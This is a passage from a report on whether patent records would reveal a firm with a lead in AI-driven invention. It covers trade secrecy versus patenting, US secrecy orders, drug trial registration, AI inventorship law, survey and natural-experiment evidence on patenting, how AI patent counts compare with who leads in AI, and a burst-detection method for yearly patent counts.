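| January 2027, first sale | The secret, its low costs, and one year in which to apply for a US patent | Nothing yet, but a rival that applied now could shut it out |
| January 2028 | The secret, plus a US defence against anyone who applies from now on | Its right to a US patent on the process |
| 2028 and 2029 | The secret and its low costs | Nothing more |
| January 2030, the rival applies | The use of the process in its US factories | Its position as the only user |
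| July 2031, the patent offices publish | The use of the process in its US factories | The secret, everywhere in the world |
| After the rival's patents are granted | The use of the process in its US factories | Probably its exports to European countries where the rival has a patent |

The firm is most exposed in 2027. If the rival had applied that June, the firm would have used the process for only five months, too short a time for the defence. It could not have obtained a US patent either, because the United States gives the patent to the first inventor to apply. On the first anniversary of its sales, the firm loses its own chance of a patent and becomes safe from later patents. A firm with a large AI research lead has little reason to fear a rival's application in that first year, so the gamble is a good one for it.

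If no rival ever finds the process, the firm does better by keeping it secret than by patenting it. A patent applied for in January 2027 would make the process public by July 2028 and expire in January 2047, while a firm that kept the process secret could still be earning money from it in 2050.

An outsider who followed the patent record would see no sign of the invention until July 2031, and would then credit it to the rival. The firm's unusually low prices or high profits in 2027 would be a better clue, although cheap energy or a subsidy could also explain them.

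### When the state keeps the secret

A government can also keep inventions out of the patent record. The USPTO screens every application for subjects that might affect national security and refers the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would do harm, the office must issue a secrecy order. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent while the order is in force. An order runs for a year, but the agency can have it renewed a year at a time if it says the national interest still requires secrecy.

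There are three types of secrecy order. The mildest aims to prevent unlawful exports and lets the inventor apply in certain other countries. Another requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. In the video *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) puts the penalty for disclosure at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation, but Hansen points out that someone whose invention never reached the market has few figures to prove a loss.

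Rehan (2026), in *Inside America's Secrecy Machine*, describes a patent that a secrecy order delayed for years. Budimir Damnjanović applied in July 2007 for a patent on a spray that protects aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The secrecy order came in January 2009, six days before the 18-month wait for publication was up. The patent office found in 2011 that the invention deserved a patent, but didn't issue it until January 2015, after the order had ended.

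The annual totals are public. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, reproduces the patent office's figures for fiscal years that end in September:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Hansen and Rehan both report 6,543 secrecy orders in force for fiscal 2025. Neither is an official source, although Rehan credits Aftergood with supplying the data. The number is small compared with the roughly 600,000 applications a year reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That article also reports about 50 new orders a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024, when about one application in 1,700 received one.

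New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, a rise that would count as a burst in any other series. The published table lists the agencies that requested them (168 for the Navy, 113 for the Air Force) but not what the inventions were. The rise could reflect inventions in submarines or AI, or a new policy of classifying more. None of the 356 new orders was a "John Doe" order, the patent office's name for one imposed on a private inventor, and Hansen counts only 18 of those in fiscal 2025. An AI laboratory with no government contracts has therefore had little reason to expect one. That could change if governments began treating its inventions as strategic assets, as the US did with thousands of inventions during the Second World War.

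British law is stricter in one respect. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* explains that the UK patent office automatically checks every application against a list of keywords and technical thresholds from the Ministry of Defence and other departments, and that an inventor can't escape a secrecy direction by withdrawing the application. In both countries, though, the process starts with a patent application, so the prospect of a secrecy order gives a secretive laboratory one more reason not to apply.

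### What medicines expose before they earn anything

Profiting from an invention while keeping it secret is hardest in medicine, because a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. Under US regulations, though, the FDA does not at first reveal that a company has asked to test a new drug on people, or has applied to sell it, unless that fact is already public.

A new drug usually becomes public when its developer registers a clinical trial. Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 and its implementing regulations, sponsors of most drug trials must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The law exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early tests, mainly of safety. An American company can therefore give a new molecule to its first volunteers without registering the trial, but must register later trials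 that test whether the drug works.

European Union law closes much of this gap. Its 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation also covers phase 1 trials and requires sponsors to submit every application through a shared database that the public can search, although sponsors can delay the release of some details. Many medical journals also refuse to publish trials that the sponsor didn't register before enrolling anyone.

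A registry entry lists the sponsor, the disease, the number of participants and the treatment. The sponsor can identify the treatment by a company code, so outsiders may learn that a laboratory has twenty new drugs in trials without learning what they are. The count is still useful for finding an AI research lead, because registration is compulsory and happens before any sale. The sponsor doesn't have to disclose in the entry whether a chemist or an AI found the molecule.

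Results are due a year after the researchers finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome. If the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug, the sponsor can delay them by up to two more years. After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 30 days to put its main review documents online. These show what the molecule is and how well it worked. The manufacturing process and the product's exact formula remain confidential, so a company whose AI invented both a drug and a cheap way to make it would have to reveal the drug but could keep the method secret.

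### Why a patent needn't mention the AI

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an AI can't be an inventor under American patent law, ruling against Stephen Thaler, who had listed an AI system as the inventor. He lost similar cases at the UK Supreme Court and the European Patent Office. Under the USPTO's November 2025 guidance, the test for inventorship is "conception", a person's definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A research goal isn't enough, because the person must have known the solution in enough detail that carrying it out took only ordinary skill.

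The guidance doesn't cover cases where an AI delivers a finished design and a person only understands it and sees that it's good. On a strict reading, no human conceived the invention, so no valid patent is possible. On a generous reading, the person had a complete idea of it once they had studied the design. The previous guidance, from February 2024, tested whether each person had contributed significantly, using a standard that courts had developed for joint inventors. The new version drops that test where only one person worked with the AI. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, argue that the law itself hasn't changed and that the office has only told examiners to look more favourably on applications. If so, a court could still strike down a patent that an examiner had granted.

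The patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Under Section 103 of the Patent Act, how someone made an invention can't count against its patentability, so an applicant gains nothing by describing the AI's work and might raise doubts about conception. A laboratory with an excellent AI would therefore be sensible to have an employee study each design closely, name that employee as the inventor and not mention the AI.

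If courts took the strict view, the laboratories whose AI worked most independently would have the most inventions they couldn't safely patent. Their disclosure share would fall as their AI improved, even if they were willing to publicize their work. A competitor sued for infringement would also have good reason to ask who conceived the invention, and the court could order the laboratory to hand over its research records. The lawsuit might then reveal the AI's part years after the patent omitted it.

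Foreign filings could reveal an AI's role sooner. South Africa, whose patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new, granted Thaler a patent in 2021 that names his AI as the inventor. Under the American guidance, an applicant can rely on a foreign application that lists both a person and an AI, but must name only the person in the American application. An outsider who compares the filings in a patent family might therefore find an AI credited abroad but not in the American patent. But few laboratories are likely to name their AI anywhere, because the USPTO won't accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that lists an AI as the sole inventor.

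## Surveys and natural experiments on patenting and secrecy

Most inventors can legally keep their inventions secret, so the share of inventions that appears in patent records depends mainly on what inventors choose. Economists have studied this choice by surveying research managers, looking for inventions in records unconnected with patents, and observing how firms reacted when the law changed. Nearly all of this evidence predates AI systems that do research, and much of it concerns American manufacturers.

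### How managers rate patents and secrecy

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the Yale survey, in which 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated several ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective) in the early 1980s. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) describes its successor, the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994, which went to 3,240 American research laboratories and received 1,478 replies. Respondents gave the percentage of their firm's recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, rather than a score.

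| Way of protecting an invention | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing skill | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Managers in the Yale survey thought that being first, or selling and servicing a product well, protected an invention better than a patent did. They rated secrecy above patents for processes but below patents for products, which fits the fact that processes are much easier to hide.

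Drugs were the exception. Managers in the drug industry rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in computers. Among the 18 industries with the most respondents, drugs was the only one where a majority rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because it's easy to check whether two molecules are identical, but hard to prove that parts of two complicated machines do the same work in the same way. Even drug companies preferred to keep their production methods secret, and in the 1994 survey they said that secrecy had protected 68% of their new processes and patents only 36%.

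By 1994 secrecy had overtaken patents for products too. Cohen and colleagues could compare 33 industries across the two surveys. Secrecy ranked first or second for products in none of them in the Yale survey but in 24 of them in 1994, even though American courts had become friendlier to patent owners in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues couldn't explain why firms' attitudes to secrecy had shifted within about ten years, but AI was not the cause.

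Managers' views of secrecy also differ between countries. In one comparison, American managers gave it a score of 51% and Japanese managers 26%. An outsider who assumed that firms in both countries patent the same share of their inventions could easily misjudge which country was inventing more.

### How many inventions firms try to patent

These scores don't measure how many inventions firms patent, since a patent that protects badly may still be worth having. Cohen and colleagues therefore also asked how often firms applied for patents. On average, weighted toward firms with larger research budgets, they applied for patents on 49% of product innovations and 31% of process innovations. Companies in drugs and medical equipment applied for patents on more than two thirds of their new products, while companies in food, textiles, glass and steel did so on fewer than 15%.

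*The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012) reviews other surveys, whose results look very inconsistent. Edwin Mansfield found in 1986 that American manufacturers patented 84% of their patentable inventions in industries where patents mattered and 66% elsewhere. Arundel and Kabla found that large European firms patented 36% of their product innovations and 25% of their process innovations. Only about 4% of innovative British companies applied for a patent between 1998 and 2006.

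Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Mansfield considered only inventions that qualified for a patent, mostly at large, established companies. The British figure is a share of companies, so it can be far lower than the share of inventions that are patented. For example, if 96 small firms make one invention each and patent none, while four large firms make 50 each and patent half, only 4% of the firms patent, but 34% of the inventions are patented. The British figure may also be slightly too low, because the researchers matched patents to companies by name and probably missed some.

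Catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs list inventions with and without patents, so they offer a check that doesn't depend on managers' answers. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) uses them to study more than 8,000 British and American exhibits between 1851 and 1915. In 1851, 11% of the British exhibits were patented. Moser's slides for the National Academies give a similar share, 15.3%, for American exhibits in 1876. The two countries had very different patent laws, but this seems to have made little difference to what inventors patented.

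The differences between industries were much larger. Inventors patented most where rivals could easily take a product apart and copy it. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, which uses the catalogues of 1851 and 1876, reports that inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments.

The main problem with the evidence from the fairs is that exhibitors chose what to show. They were unlikely to display a secret factory process, so the catalogues probably miss many secret inventions, and the true share of inventions with patents may have been even lower. On the other hand, some exhibits may have been admired for their workmanship and contained nothing a patent office would have considered new.

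### What managers' answers can't show

The points on the Yale survey's scale have no fixed meaning, so managers who hold the same view may give different scores. Managers also disagreed about what counted as their industry. When Levin and colleagues asked one manager about air and gas compressors, he asked whether they meant large, medium or small ones, because he thought the technologies were fundamentally different. They invited him to mark any answers that varied with size, but he marked none.

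Percentages are easier to compare, but managers can misread the question. Cohen and colleagues discarded replies in which the patented shares of products and processes added up to exactly 100%, because those managers had probably read the two shares as parts of one total. Answers also depend on who responds. In a survey of companies' in-house patent lawyers that Hall and colleagues cite, half named patents as the company's most valuable intellectual property and only 12% named trade secrets. Research managers would probably have answered differently.

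Even an accurate percentage wouldn't convert a count of patents into a count of inventions, because firms often take out several patents to protect one product. In the 1940s, Du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon to stop rivals from selling them. Hewlett-Packard held about 50 patents just on how ink flows through the head of its inkjet printer. Counting patent families doesn't solve this problem, since each nylon substitute is a separate invention with its own family. In the 1994 survey, 82% of respondents said they had filed their latest product patent application partly to block rivals' patents.

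The surveys are good evidence that patenting varies greatly between industries and that firms hide processes more than products, but weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

### What inventors do after they apply

Inventors who apply for a patent rarely seem to mind early publication. Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde studied 1.8 million granted patents filed between 1995 and 2005 to see how often applicants who file only in the United States opt out of it. According to Georgia Tech's *Inventors choose to reveal their secret sauce before patent approval*, about 85% of those who could have opted out since 2000 let the patent office publish their applications after 18 months. Small American inventors, whom critics of early publication had wanted to protect, opted out no more often than others.

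About half of all US patents had no foreign counterpart, and inventors opted out of early publication for 15% of these, or only seven or eight of every hundred US patents. Graham and Hegde also found that these opted-out patents were the least valuable by the measures they used. They suggest that early publication may help inventors by warning off competitors or attracting licensees, but they did not test either explanation.

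Confidentiality requires an extra step from the applicant, so some of the 85% may simply have accepted the default. The study also covers only granted patents, which is a more serious limitation for judging secrecy in general. It leaves out failed and withdrawn applications, as well as inventions nobody tried to patent.

That omission explains how inventors can be relaxed about publication while keeping so many inventions out of the record. Those who care about secrecy mostly don't apply for patents. Suppose American firms make 100 new products and apply for patents on 49 of them, as in the 1994 survey. At Graham and Hegde's rates, about four of the 49 would stay confidential until the office grants the patent, while the other 51 products would never enter the patent record. This calculation combines different years and samples, but the difference between four and 51 is large enough that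 the conclusion would hold even with considerable error.

An outsider looking for signs of an AI research lead can therefore predict fairly well how long an invention will take to appear in the patent record, even if it has only an American patent. The bigger problem is the share of inventions that are disclosed at all.

### What firms do when secrecy becomes safer

Trade secrets normally leave no record that researchers can count. Hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil or gas, is an exception. Some American states require companies to disclose every chemical in the fluid unless they can show that a chemical is a trade secret. Regulators can therefore see that a well uses a secret ingredient, even if they don't know what it is.

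Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, used these records to study the federal trade secrets act of 2016. The act served as a natural experiment because it strengthened protection most in states whose own laws had protected secrets poorly, which let researchers compare more affected and less affected firms. Kapacinskaite's INSEAD Knowledge article, *Want More Innovation?*, gives the main results for more than 47,000 wells between 2014 and 2018. In Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where the law changed most, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points. The average share of ingredients that a well's operator kept secret rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a starting level of 2.2%.

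Companies didn't patent less as a result. They also obtained more secret ingredients from other firms, perhaps because they had become less afraid that a business partner would steal a recipe. We wouldn't expect that increase if each company were hoarding its own secrets.

Companies might have started calling old ingredients trade secrets because the label had become more useful, which would exaggerate the act's effect. But Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found that the secret ingredients had also become more novel, which relabelling wouldn't explain. The comparison relies heavily on three states, so a change in energy prices that affected them differently could distort it. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite tested other explanations and still concluded that the act had caused the rise.

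If other industries behave the same way, a firm's disclosure share can fall even though its number of patents does not, as happened at the example laboratory that kept its new inventions secret.

### Whether the missing inventions are the valuable ones

Anton and Yao's model predicts that firms patent their smaller inventions and keep the largest secret. Most of the evidence on products contradicts this. Moser found that high-quality exhibits were more likely to be patented than ordinary ones. Hall and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which firms with innovations that were new to the world relied more on patents than on secrecy. In the 1994 survey, the most common main reason managers gave for not patenting a recent invention was difficulty showing that it was new, so many unpatented inventions are probably minor.

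Some unpatented inventions are clearly valuable, though. In the same survey, 24% of managers said their main reason for not patenting was how much an application would reveal, which would be of little concern if the invention weren't worth copying. The fracturing wells with secret ingredients produced on average 26% more oil and 6% more gas than the others. That doesn't prove that the secrets were responsible, because companies may have used their best recipes at their best sites. The 2016 act led companies to use secret ingredients in many more wells but had only a limited additional effect on the output of such wells.

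Hall and colleagues also mention a 2011 ruling that Kolon Industries owed DuPont $919.9 million for stealing 149 trade secrets about Kevlar, a strong synthetic fibre. That is about $6 million per secret, whereas US patents sold in 2012 averaged about $370,000. They admit that such comparisons are naive. Companies are unlikely to sue over worthless secrets, so the ones that courts put a value on are bound to be unusually valuable.

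An important new product that rivals could copy will probably appear in a patent. For important new processes, neither the surveys nor the natural experiments show how much is missing from patent records. A single secret process could be worth more than everything a firm has patented because, as Cohen and colleagues warn, a method that protects only 10% of a firm's innovations may still protect 90% of their value.

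### Disclosure shares by industry

The table gives rough ranges for the disclosure share in patents. Most figures come from Cohen and colleagues, but the lower ends of the ranges for all manufacturing come from the European survey. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Industry | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | over 67% | over 40% |
| Medical equipment | over 67% | – |
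| All manufacturing | 36–49% | 25–31% |
| Communications equipment | – | over 40% |
| Machine tools, electronic components | – | under 10% |
| Food | under 15% | – |
| Textiles, glass, steel | under 15% | under 10% |

These figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because they count applications, some of which never become public, and come mostly from large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers. Among small Finnish companies in one survey, 62% relied on secrecy and only 16% patented. The table omits software because the surveys covered manufacturing, but Hall and colleagues report that American software start-ups largely avoid patents.

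In the formula at the start of this report, the example laboratory had a disclosure share of 40%, which fell to 13% once it began to hide new inventions. Both figures are realistic. Textile and steel companies normally have disclosure shares of 15% or less, so a laboratory that patented as little as they do wouldn't look unusual.

The mix of inventions matters as much as the total. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 new products a year and applies for patents on 49 of them. An AI then adds 200 new processes a year. If the laboratory applies for patents on 31% of these, its yearly applications rise to 111. If the processes are for making steel or electronic components and it applies for patents on at most 10%, tripling its inventions raises its applications to no more than 69, an increase of at most 41%. The same AI would be far more visible if it designed medicines, though trials would take years.

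### Why an AI leader might behave differently

The firms in these studies usually had competitors close behind them, so they had more reason to patent than a laboratory with a large AI research lead would. Such a laboratory would also be first in many fields at once, and managers in both surveys rated being first above patents as a form of protection.

AI inventions may also be unusually easy to hide. Kapacinskaite argues that secrecy works best where technology changes quickly and reverse engineering is difficult, and gives algorithms as an example. She mentions that Google DeepMind has recently become more secretive. An AI that invents in house could also reduce the number of people who know a secret and could take it to a competitor. One chief executive complained to researchers, "Our trade secrets are constantly getting passed around." However, contractors and factory staff would still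 have to learn a process before they could use it.

Other differences would push the disclosure share up. The surveyed manufacturers could earn money from a secret process by using it in their own plants. An AI laboratory that invents a better alloy but owns no foundry has to build one, buy one or sell the invention to a company that has one. Buyers are likely to want a patent, and Levin and colleagues note that patents may be the most marketable asset a small technology company has. A state or a conglomerate with its own factories could keep much more secret.

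An AI leader might also use patents more aggressively. Du Pont's chemists found more than 200 substitutes for nylon themselves, but a capable AI might propose thousands of variants of an invention in a week. The patent office would reject some of them, and the leader would still have to pay fees and lawyers. Even so, a surge in the leader's patents might contain only a handful of important inventions, each patented alongside hundreds of variants to keep competitors out.

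## Patent counts compared with who leads in AI

Anyone can test the models that AI companies sell, so outsiders know roughly who is ahead without looking at patents. They can therefore check directly whether patent counts show who leads. If the counts were a good guide, the makers of the best models would rank near the top.

This comparison covers only patents on AI itself, such as training methods and chatbot features. It can't show whether patents would reveal that a company's AI was unusually good at inventing other things.

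### Who leads and who files

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score when it came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model of that name took the record in September 2026. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) names OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as the model families that set the standard at the frontier in 2024.

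The table compares these companies with others that file many patents. The first two columns come from IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) and cover all kinds of AI. The last column comes from WIPO and covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and computer code. A dash means there is no figure.

| Company | US applications, 2025 | Worldwide applications, 2025 | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 |
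|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 | 777 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 585 | – | 865 |
| Nvidia | 401 | – | 497 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | – |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | – |

Patent counts seem to reflect a company's size and legal habits more than the quality of its AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together filed one twentieth as many US patent applications as Samsung. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model matched ChatGPT and caused Nvidia's shares to fall sharply in early 2025, has no patents on its technology. Google ranks high in both patents and models, but like Samsung and Microsoft, it is also a large, established company that has patented heavily for years.

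Patent counts reflect AI leadership somewhat better when they cover a narrower field. In the IFI CLAIMS ranking for generative AI, Google comes first and Samsung falls to fifth. Buntz (2025), in *AI patent volume*, found that Samsung published 9,982 AI patent documents between January 2023 and October 2024, more than any other company in a panel of 500. Only about 20 of them explicitly concerned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, compared with about 170 for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A narrower search removes irrelevant patents, but it still misses inventions that OpenAI and Anthropic never tried to patent.

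The rankings also change too quickly to reflect who is ahead. Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025) covered the previous edition, in which Google led in the United States and Samsung came fourth. Samsung rose to first place a year later, but few people would conclude that it had overtaken Google in AI.

IFI CLAIMS advises investors to examine patents before betting on who will win the AI race, but its own figures would have steered them away from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company acknowledges that some firms prefer trade secrets, and it quotes Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as saying that "patents are for the weak".

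OpenAI's patents reveal little about how it builds its models. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* describes the eleven US patents and applications that had appeared by August 2024. The granted ones cover uses of a language model, such as editing text or writing code, and describe the model and its training only in broad terms. Some were granted nine or ten months after filing, so a leading company that seeks a quick grant can appear in the patent record well before the usual 18-month publication date. But by the time these patents appeared, the public had known of OpenAI's lead for over a year, since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

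### What each count measures

IFI CLAIMS found 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, while WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families. Families should be fewer than applications, so the two organisations must define AI very differently. IFI CLAIMS identifies AI patents using a list of keywords and the technical codes that patent offices assign, and small changes to such a list can add or remove thousands of patents.

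The sources also disagree about OpenAI. IFI CLAIMS reports that OpenAI filed 35 applications worldwide in 2025 alone, whereas WIPO reports 35 as the total OpenAI held late that year. These can't both be right if they count the same thing, since IPKat had already found eleven in 2024. The difference matters little here because OpenAI's total is tiny either way.

A bigger problem is that IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) described the IFI CLAIMS figures as filings from 2025. When it reported them in late July 2026, most applications first filed after January 2025 would still have been confidential. The figures probably count applications published in 2025, many of which date from 2023 or 2024, or else they miss a large share of the year's filings. Either way, they would not show whether a company had changed its patent policy in mid-2025.

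Counting patents by company name also causes errors, because it can miss those held by subsidiaries. When Buntz added subsidiaries' patents to their parent companies' counts, Sony's total almost doubled and Alphabet's rose by 30%. Press reports can introduce mistakes too. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports that 15% of AI patents worldwide concern agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In the IFI CLAIMS report, 15% is the American share and the worldwide share is 9%.

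### A burst that followed a public breakthrough

WIPO's count of new generative AI patent families roughly doubled, from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025. WIPO attributes the increase to the research and investment that followed ChatGPT. In 2024 it had predicted the increase, based on the usual delay between filing and publication.

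Patents did surge, but the surge didn't show who was leading. It peaked more than two years after OpenAI released the product that set it off, and nearly all the patents belonged to other companies. When a leader shows that something is possible, the resulting surge in patents may come from its rivals.

Some of the growth was in technology that the leaders had already moved on from. Generative adversarial networks are an older kind of image generator that trains two neural networks against each other. WIPO says they are no longer at the forefront of generative AI, yet patent families on them more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 2,370 to 5,245.

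Inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 of the more than 56,000 patent families published in 2024 and 2025. American inventors published about 4,380 in 2025, although their number was growing faster. Only about 9% of families published in 2025 appeared in more than one country, partly because Chinese applicants usually file only at home. State Grid, China's main electricity company, has more generative AI patent families than Google but isn't ahead of it in AI research. It may have found many good uses for AI in running power lines.

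### How SoftBank produced a burst without a research lead

WIPO counts 2,985 generative AI patent families from SoftBank, but few people would rank the company among the leaders in AI research. Only seven of those families became public before 2024. Almost all the rest came out in 2025, after the 18-month publication delay, so SoftBank must have filed most of them in the second half of 2023.

At the time, the group had little advanced AI of its own. Its telecoms company was still building a computing platform for generative AI that October (SoftBank, 2023). More than two years later, another part of the group was still developing Sarashina, a language model for Japanese (SB Intuitions, *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, 2025).

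WIPO links the patents to SoftBank's broad investment in AI, including its stake in OpenAI and its part in Stargate, an American data-centre project. But Stargate began in 2025, so it can't explain applications from 2023.

The company's own account of that year suggests a simpler explanation. In *CEO Message* (Son, 2023), SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in July that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months. He expected that "most of them will turn out to be duds". He often had ideas in his sleep, wrote them in a notebook and sent his team a photograph of the page. SoftBank had also just held a competition for employees to suggest uses of generative AI, and received about 52,000 entries in ten days.

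Son doesn't mention patents, so the connection is an inference, but the timing fits well because the competition ended just before the filings began. SoftBank could have produced all of the filings by turning only about 6% of the suggestions into applications.

A similar contest that SoftBank held for students in 2025 is also consistent with this. Students described their ideas in an online form and could enter as often as they liked. Under SoftBank's (2025) published rules, entrants gave the company the right to patent their ideas. Its patent staff could add examples to strengthen an application, and the student wouldn't see the text before SoftBank filed it. Patent law doesn't require a working prototype, so a company can apply for a patent based on a paragraph in a form without doing any experiments.

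SoftBank's filings distorted Japan's statistics. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, an average increase of 210% a year. Without SoftBank, the 2025 total would have been about 860 and the average increase about 47% a year. SoftBank also accounted for roughly a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025.

Buntz counted 4,306 AI patent publications for IBM in 2023 but only 1,992 in the first ten months of 2024, a drop of about 44% when annualized. IBM had announced a change in its patent strategy a few years earlier, and an outsider who didn't know that might have thought its research was collapsing.

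### Other causes of patent bursts

Governments can cause a burst of patenting by subsidising it. From 1999, Chinese provinces introduced subsidies that covered applicants' fees, and some added a reward for each patent granted. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent Statistics*, estimated that the subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30%. They also found that some subsidies encouraged applications with narrower claims, which are easier to get through examination but protect less.

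In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the middle of that year and to phase out rewards for granted patents by 2025. Direct subsidies are therefore a weaker explanation for China's surge in generative AI patenting than for its earlier patent surges. Companies still have other incentives to patent. For example, owning patents helps a company qualify as a high-technology enterprise, which lowers its corporation tax rate from 25% to 15%.

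Changes in the law or in how companies manage research can have a similar effect. Kortum and Lerner (1999), in *What Is Behind the Recent Surge in Patenting?*, examined a sharp rise in American patenting that began in the mid-1980s. Many people credited the Federal Circuit, which Congress had created in 1982 and which tended to favour patent owners. Kortum and Lerner worked out what each possible cause would do to the data:

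- A friendlier American court should make foreigners patent more in the United States as well, but shouldn't make Americans patent more abroad. In fact, Americans also patented more abroad, and foreigners showed no comparable surge in the United States.
- New technologies such as biotechnology and software should produce a rise mainly in their own fields. The actual rise was much broader.

They concluded that American companies had probably become better at managing research and had moved it toward practical problems. They reached this conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives, so it is less well supported than their case against the court as an explanation.

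The court did matter in at least one industry. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) found that American semiconductor firms roughly doubled the patents they obtained per dollar of research spending between 1982 and 1992. In interviews, managers said they had built large portfolios to bargain with rivals that might otherwise sue them. Axios reports that OpenAI has promised to use its patents only "defensively", which suggests a similar motive, though on a far smaller scale.

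Kortum and Lerner's method would help explain a burst of patent filings from an AI laboratory. If only one country's filings rose, a subsidy or legal change would be a likely cause. If the laboratory filed more in many fields and many countries, its research had probably become more productive, but the method couldn't show whether better AI or better management was the reason.

AI can also increase patenting without producing new inventions, by lowering the cost of drafting applications. Suppose a firm has 50 inventions worth more than $15,000 each to patent, and another 100 worth between $5,000 and $15,000. If a lawyer charges $15,000 per application, the firm patents 50. If drafting software cuts the cost to $5,000, it patents all 150. Applicants don't have to say what software they used, so it's hard to measure how often this happens.

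Drafting tools haven't caused an obvious rise in US patent applications so far. Briefly's *IFI Report* shows a 9% fall in applications, apparently in 2025, after a record high. Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS wondered whether companies were turning to trade secrets or the fall was a late effect of the pandemic. The effect of the latest drafting tools may not be visible yet because applications are published after a delay.

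### Fields where AI does the inventing

A fall in total applications also doesn't support the idea that AI has already caused a general surge in invention. But one company could still have a research lead. If a field normally has 10,000 applications a year and the leader adds 200, the total rises by only 2%. To detect such a lead, outsiders would have to count each company's patents separately in fields such as materials and chemistry.

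The closest figures in the WIPO report are for generative AI that works with molecules, genes and proteins. There were 523 such patent families in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025. The category grew much more slowly than generative AI as a whole, and its share of generative AI patent families fell from 3.7% to 2% over the two years. Most of these patents cover AI tools for biology and chemistry, not what the tools discover.

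IFI CLAIMS's 2025 ranking of the fields with the fastest growth in patent applications leans toward energy and the environment. Better AI could have contributed to that growth, but so could climate policy or data centres' demand for electricity.

### Detecting a burst with Kleinberg's method

Statistical methods can at least determine whether a rise is too large and lasting to be chance. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced one of the best-known methods. Kleinberg developed it for streams of documents such as emails and research papers, but it also works for patents.

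The method assumes that the source of the documents is always in either a normal or a burst state, and that it produces more of them in a burst. For each period, the method gives each state a penalty, which is larger the worse the observed number of documents fits that state's expected rate. Moving from normal to burst adds another penalty, so that one unusual year doesn't count as a burst, but moving back adds none. The method then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty.

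Kleinberg worked with the gaps between documents, or with the share of relevant documents in each batch. For a short series of yearly counts, a simpler version is enough. If patents arrive independently at a normal rate of λ a year and at twice that rate in a burst, the saving from treating a year with r patents as part of a burst is:

saving = r × ln 2 − λ

If a laboratory normally publishes 20 patents a year, a year with 29 or more fits the burst state better than the normal one. The penalty for entering a burst is the natural logarithm of the number of years in the series, or 2.1 for eight years.

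| Year | Patents | Saving from calling it a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −6.8 |
| 2 | 22 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 18 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 21 | −5.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 33 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 41 | 8.4 |

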